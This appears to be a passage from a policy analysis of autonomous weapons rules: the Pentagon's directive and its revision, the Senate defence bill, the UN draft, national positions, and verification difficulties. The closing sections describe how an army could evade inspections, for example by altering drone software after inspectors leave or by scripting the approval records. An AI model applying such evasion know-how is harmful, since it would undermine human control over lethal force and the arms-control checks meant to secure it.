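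Nobody outside the government knows how often officials have used the senior reviews. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked four years later, the Pentagon declined to discuss reviews of particular weapons. The reviews may have discouraged the armed services from proposing risky weapons, or the exemptions may have covered everything they wanted to build. Since 2024, a law has required the Pentagon to report periodically to Congress on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Those reports could help Congress learn how often officials use the reviews, but the public might not find out.

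### What the weapon has to be able to do

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and they can exercise that judgement by choosing the area, the type of target and the time of launch. The Pentagon itself sometimes describes the rule wrongly. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed Defense Department official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon contradicts this.

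The directive sets requirements for deactivating systems, securing them, and ending engagements that exceed the intended time and area. These requirements match the three parts of controllability. Anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity must be proportionate to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could cause.

A drone with no radio link might search 20 square kilometres for rocket launchers and shut itself down after 30 minutes. It would meet the rule on time and area if its navigation worked. Its operators could deactivate it before launch, and the rule on deactivation procedures does not specify that they must be able to do so afterwards. But the directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Nobody could do that to this drone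 in flight, although it might detect some faults and stop by itself. The reviewers would have good grounds for refusing it, but the directive would also allow them to approve it.

In October 2026 GAO published a survey that gives some evidence of how closely developers follow the Pentagon's wider guidance. It covered ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten posts.

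The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so ten answers are weak evidence of how common these problems are. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, not all were weapons, and the principles come from a memo that is not binding. But the directive requires monitoring before officials can approve fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review. An official who does not know whether anyone will do the monitoring would need to settle that before the review.

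### From "loss of control" to "interfering"

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required designers to guard against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which describes a takeover. The 2023 version refers instead to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". In another passage, the revision cut the phrase about losing control without replacing it, leaving only a general duty to minimise failures and their consequences.

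Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic objected to these deletions. They argue that "control" is the right word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to keep a weapon from causing harm. They note that American diplomats have repeatedly opposed the word at the UN. An unnamed Pentagon official told campaigners in January 2023 that the department had removed "control" "for technical accuracy" and because people had asked how the word differed from "judgment".

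The deleted phrase is about takeover, which nobody would confuse with a commander's judgement, so neither side's argument fits it very well. The official's point about accuracy is better, because "interfering" also covers jamming and spoofing. The new wording is therefore broader, but it no longer singles out takeover, the worst case.

The deletion could matter because the 2023 version defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level. If an enemy seized a drone and landed it to study its software, the army would have lost control of its weapon, but on a narrow reading there would be no unintended engagement because nobody was attacked. The separate duty to design against interference still covers this case, so the deletion reduces the policy's clarity more than the protection it provides.

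The clinic and Human Rights Watch also criticise the revision because tests now have to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon is robust, rather than "ensure" it, as in the 2012 version. The new wording seems more realistic, since testers cannot try every condition. Its weakness is that the directive gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient.

### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to replace its January 2023 directive. The directive was still in place in July, when Just Security published proposals for tightening its definitions. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December. Congress may learn of a change before the public does, because a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify its defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

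The White House left the Pentagon a lot of discretion, since the update only has to respect the chain of command and fit the order's general policies. The order also asked defence and intelligence officials for standard AI testing methods within 120 days.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS he feared that the Pentagon would change policy without thinking through the consequences. Horowitz was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, though that is less reassuring about mistakes that harm people on the other side.

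CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the update should also treat software as a weapon if it selects targets and directs drones to attack them. This would close a gap. An army could buy drones that each obey an order to hit a particular object, then let a program on a server issue the orders. Each drone on its own would look semi-autonomous. The directive's definitions could already cover this combination, since they require an operator to select the target and define an operator as a person, but making this explicit would help. The paper goes too far in including any software agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", because that could cover a program that plans fuel deliveries.

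### The Senate's defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee put some of the directive's ideas into its version of the defence bill for 2027. If these become law, only Congress will be able to change them, whereas a defence secretary can rewrite the directive. The bill would require autonomous weapons to have fail-safes and a way for people to intervene, and the Pentagon to keep records of incidents. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety testing.

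The bill would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the directive also uses and that neither document defines. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law that puts people at the centre of decisions about force.

The duty to report incidents may be the most useful part, because regular reports would give Congress at least some failure rates. The lack of published rates makes it hard to judge whether people or machines make more mistakes. The reports would be more useful if they also counted near misses, since serious failures are rare and a few years of reports may include too few to compare weapons.

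A separate bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 4697, defines the "designated commander" of each autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon as the highest-ranking officer who exercises command authority over it. Naming one officer would make it easier to assign responsibility, but that officer could be a general who did not know about the attack rather than the captain who launched the weapon.

The committee's bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it in the summer of 2026. Both houses must pass the same text before the president can sign it, and negotiators often drop provisions in the process. Presidents signed the last three annual defence acts between 18 and 23 December, so the start of December 2026 would normally be too early to count on any of these provisions becoming law.

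### The UN draft

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. Their expert group's draft text would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to provide it, three of which concern what happens after launch.

One requirement is that the weapon can be deactivated or can destroy or disable itself. A munition that nobody can recall could therefore comply by having a timer that destroys or disables it. This is weaker than requiring a way to recall the weapon, but a timer works even when communications are jammed.

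Another is a limit on how long and over what area the weapon operates. The draft sets no maximum for either. Like the American directive, it leaves the figures to whoever plans the attack.

The draft would also prevent a weapon from significantly changing the parameters of its mission without a human decision. Of the three requirements, this is the strictest for a weapon that has lost contact. A drone with orders to attack launchers in one valley could not follow them into the next because it reasoned that its commander would approve. Hepworth and colleagues' imaginary ambulance, which took an unapproved detour, might also break such a rule if it were a weapon. Whether a weapon breaks the rule depends largely on what "significantly" means and how broadly the commander wrote the orders. Switching from one truck to another is a change if the mission was to destroy a particular truck, but not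 if it was to destroy any truck in the area.

The UN's guidance on protection against takeover is weaker than the American directive, which requires safeguards against hacking and false data. Under guiding principles that the convention's members endorsed in 2019, governments should consider such safeguards when they develop or acquire these weapons, but a government could do so and decide not to pay for them.

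### What the 2026 meetings settled

The expert group's September 2026 report kept the agreed definition, which covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target. Governments had argued about the definition for years, and they would struggle to regulate these weapons without one. But the definition itself imposes no obligations. A government could also argue that, because the definition joins the three verbs with "and", it excludes a weapon that selects from a list of objects people have already identified.

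In November the convention's review conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument. This goes further than the expert group's previous mandate, from 2023, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind it would be. Diplomats use "elaborate" to mean drafting a treaty, as well as in its ordinary sense of adding detail. In 2019, for example, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and adopted the finished convention five years later. "Instrument" is less promising for supporters of a treaty, since it can also mean a non-binding political declaration.

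The draft's rules on deactivation, time, area and mission parameters remain proposals until governments agree on a text. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block agreement. None blocked the November decision to draft a text, but agreeing on its contents is harder.

### For and against a treaty

By early 2023, more than 70 countries and the ICRC considered a new treaty necessary, urgent and achievable, according to the International Human Rights Clinic. Most of them want to ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and to set rules that keep all other autonomous weapons under such control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by the end of 2026.

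National policies can change with the government, which is a good argument for a treaty. Trump ordered a rewrite of the American rules, and another president could do the same. A treaty is harder to abandon, and it would apply to countries that have published no policy. The general law of war also leaves practical questions open. It requires commanders to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, if they feasibly can, but it doesn't specify that weapons must be designed to make cancelling feasible.

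The United States has argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and that autonomy can protect civilians by making attacks more precise. The White House repeated the claim about protecting civilians in the June order. American officials have preferred voluntary commitments. Their 2021 proposal for a code of conduct won little support, according to Human Rights Watch, but more than 50 countries have endorsed a political declaration they launched in 2023. Under the declaration, governments should be able to disengage or deactivate military AI that behaves in unintended ways, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the law should require an off switch.

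Flexibility is the best reason for voluntary rules. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date six months after officials write it. A treaty that required a radio link, for example, could stop an army from using a safer method invented later. But a duty to limit how long a weapon operates and over what area would go out of date much more slowly, as the century-old rule on torpedoes that miss suggests.

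Russia also argues that existing law is sufficient. Its diplomats have accepted at the UN that people should be able to change what an autonomous weapon is doing or deactivate it, but they want each state to decide what form control should take. A rule requiring human control adds little if each state can define control for itself. In 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The United States joined Russia in opposing a similar resolution in 2025.

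### China and India

China supports a ban in principle, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. Its 2022 paper for the expert group lists five features of an "unacceptable" weapon: it is lethal, works without any human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed what people expected. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, a stop command alone would make it acceptable. China describes acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time. Taken literally, this requirement is stricter than the American directive, since a weapon like the Harpy would fail it. It's unclear whether China would apply it so strictly to its own weapons.

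India voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It considers a binding treaty premature and wants the discussion to stay within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where every member has a veto. India borders two nuclear-armed rivals, both of which are developing or buying military drones. Its position is consistent with the game-theory model in which a country keeps human override only if it trusts its rivals to do the same.

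### Why compliance is hard to check

One line of software may determine whether a drone needs a person's approval, and the drone's owner can change that line after inspectors have left. Some other rules would be harder to break unnoticed, as the table shows.

| Rule | What an inspector would examine | How the owner could break it later |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon can receive a stop order | The receiver, and how the software responds to it | Change the software so that it ignores the order |
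| The weapon stops after a set time | Battery, fuel or a mechanical timer | Fit new parts to every weapon |
| The weapon stays in a set area | Software, map and navigation sensors | Load a different map |
| A person approves each attack | Software, settings and records of approvals | Change a setting |

Inspecting a sample of weapons would help only for a while. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones and has altered 50 of them to attack without approval. Inspectors who check 20 drones at random have about a 64% chance of finding at least one altered drone. If the army waits until the inspectors leave and then alters all 1,000 with an update, the inspectors have no chance of finding one.

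Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. If they later found a drone with a different fingerprint, they would know its software had changed, but not whether the owner had removed the approval step or fixed a navigation fault. Drone software in a war may need updates every few weeks, so different fingerprints would soon be normal. Inspectors would need to read the new code each time, and few armies would let them, partly because the code could help an enemy design decoys.

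Control stations could also keep secure records of who approved each attack and when. Investigators could compare these records with known strikes, and a strike with no matching approval would be suspicious. The records should be kept at the station rather than on the drone so that they survive when the drone explodes. But a record of a button press does not show that the person looked at the target, and a government could cheat by writing a program to press the button.

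If CSIS is right that software controlling many drones at once will make the important decisions, investigators will learn less about whether a human was in control, even from a captured drone. They could tell that the drone waited for an order, but not whether the order came from an officer or a server.

The Pentagon's reviewers have access to the code, the test results and the engineers, so their job is easier than foreign inspectors' would be. They still need enough staff to use that access, and outsiders have to take their findings on trust. Congress's auditors can partly offset this within the United States, but no international body has similar powers over anyone's autonomous weapons.

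### Agreements without inspectors

Governments sometimes comply with agreements that have no inspections. A 1995 protocol to the same UN convention bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Nobody inspects for them, yet no army is known to have adopted such lasers as standard weapons. The ban on biological weapons is a much worse precedent, because the Soviet Union joined it in the 1970s and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years.

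Armies had other ways to do what blinding lasers do, so they lost little by giving them up. Autonomous weapons are likely to give armies a much larger advantage, especially under jamming, so governments would have more reason to cheat on a ban. Governments may also leave a treaty openly if a threat grows. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the danger from Russia.

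Negotiators could make cheating slower and easier to detect by writing more of the rules about hardware. An inspector can measure how long a drone flies on a full battery, but not "context-appropriate human judgement and control". If an agreement limited a class of drones that search for their own targets to 30 minutes of flight, an owner would have to refit each drone to break the limit. Complying with the limit would not show that a person had made a good decision before launch. The limit would also be hard to apply to drones that can either be flown by a pilot or search by themselves, unless it covered both uses.
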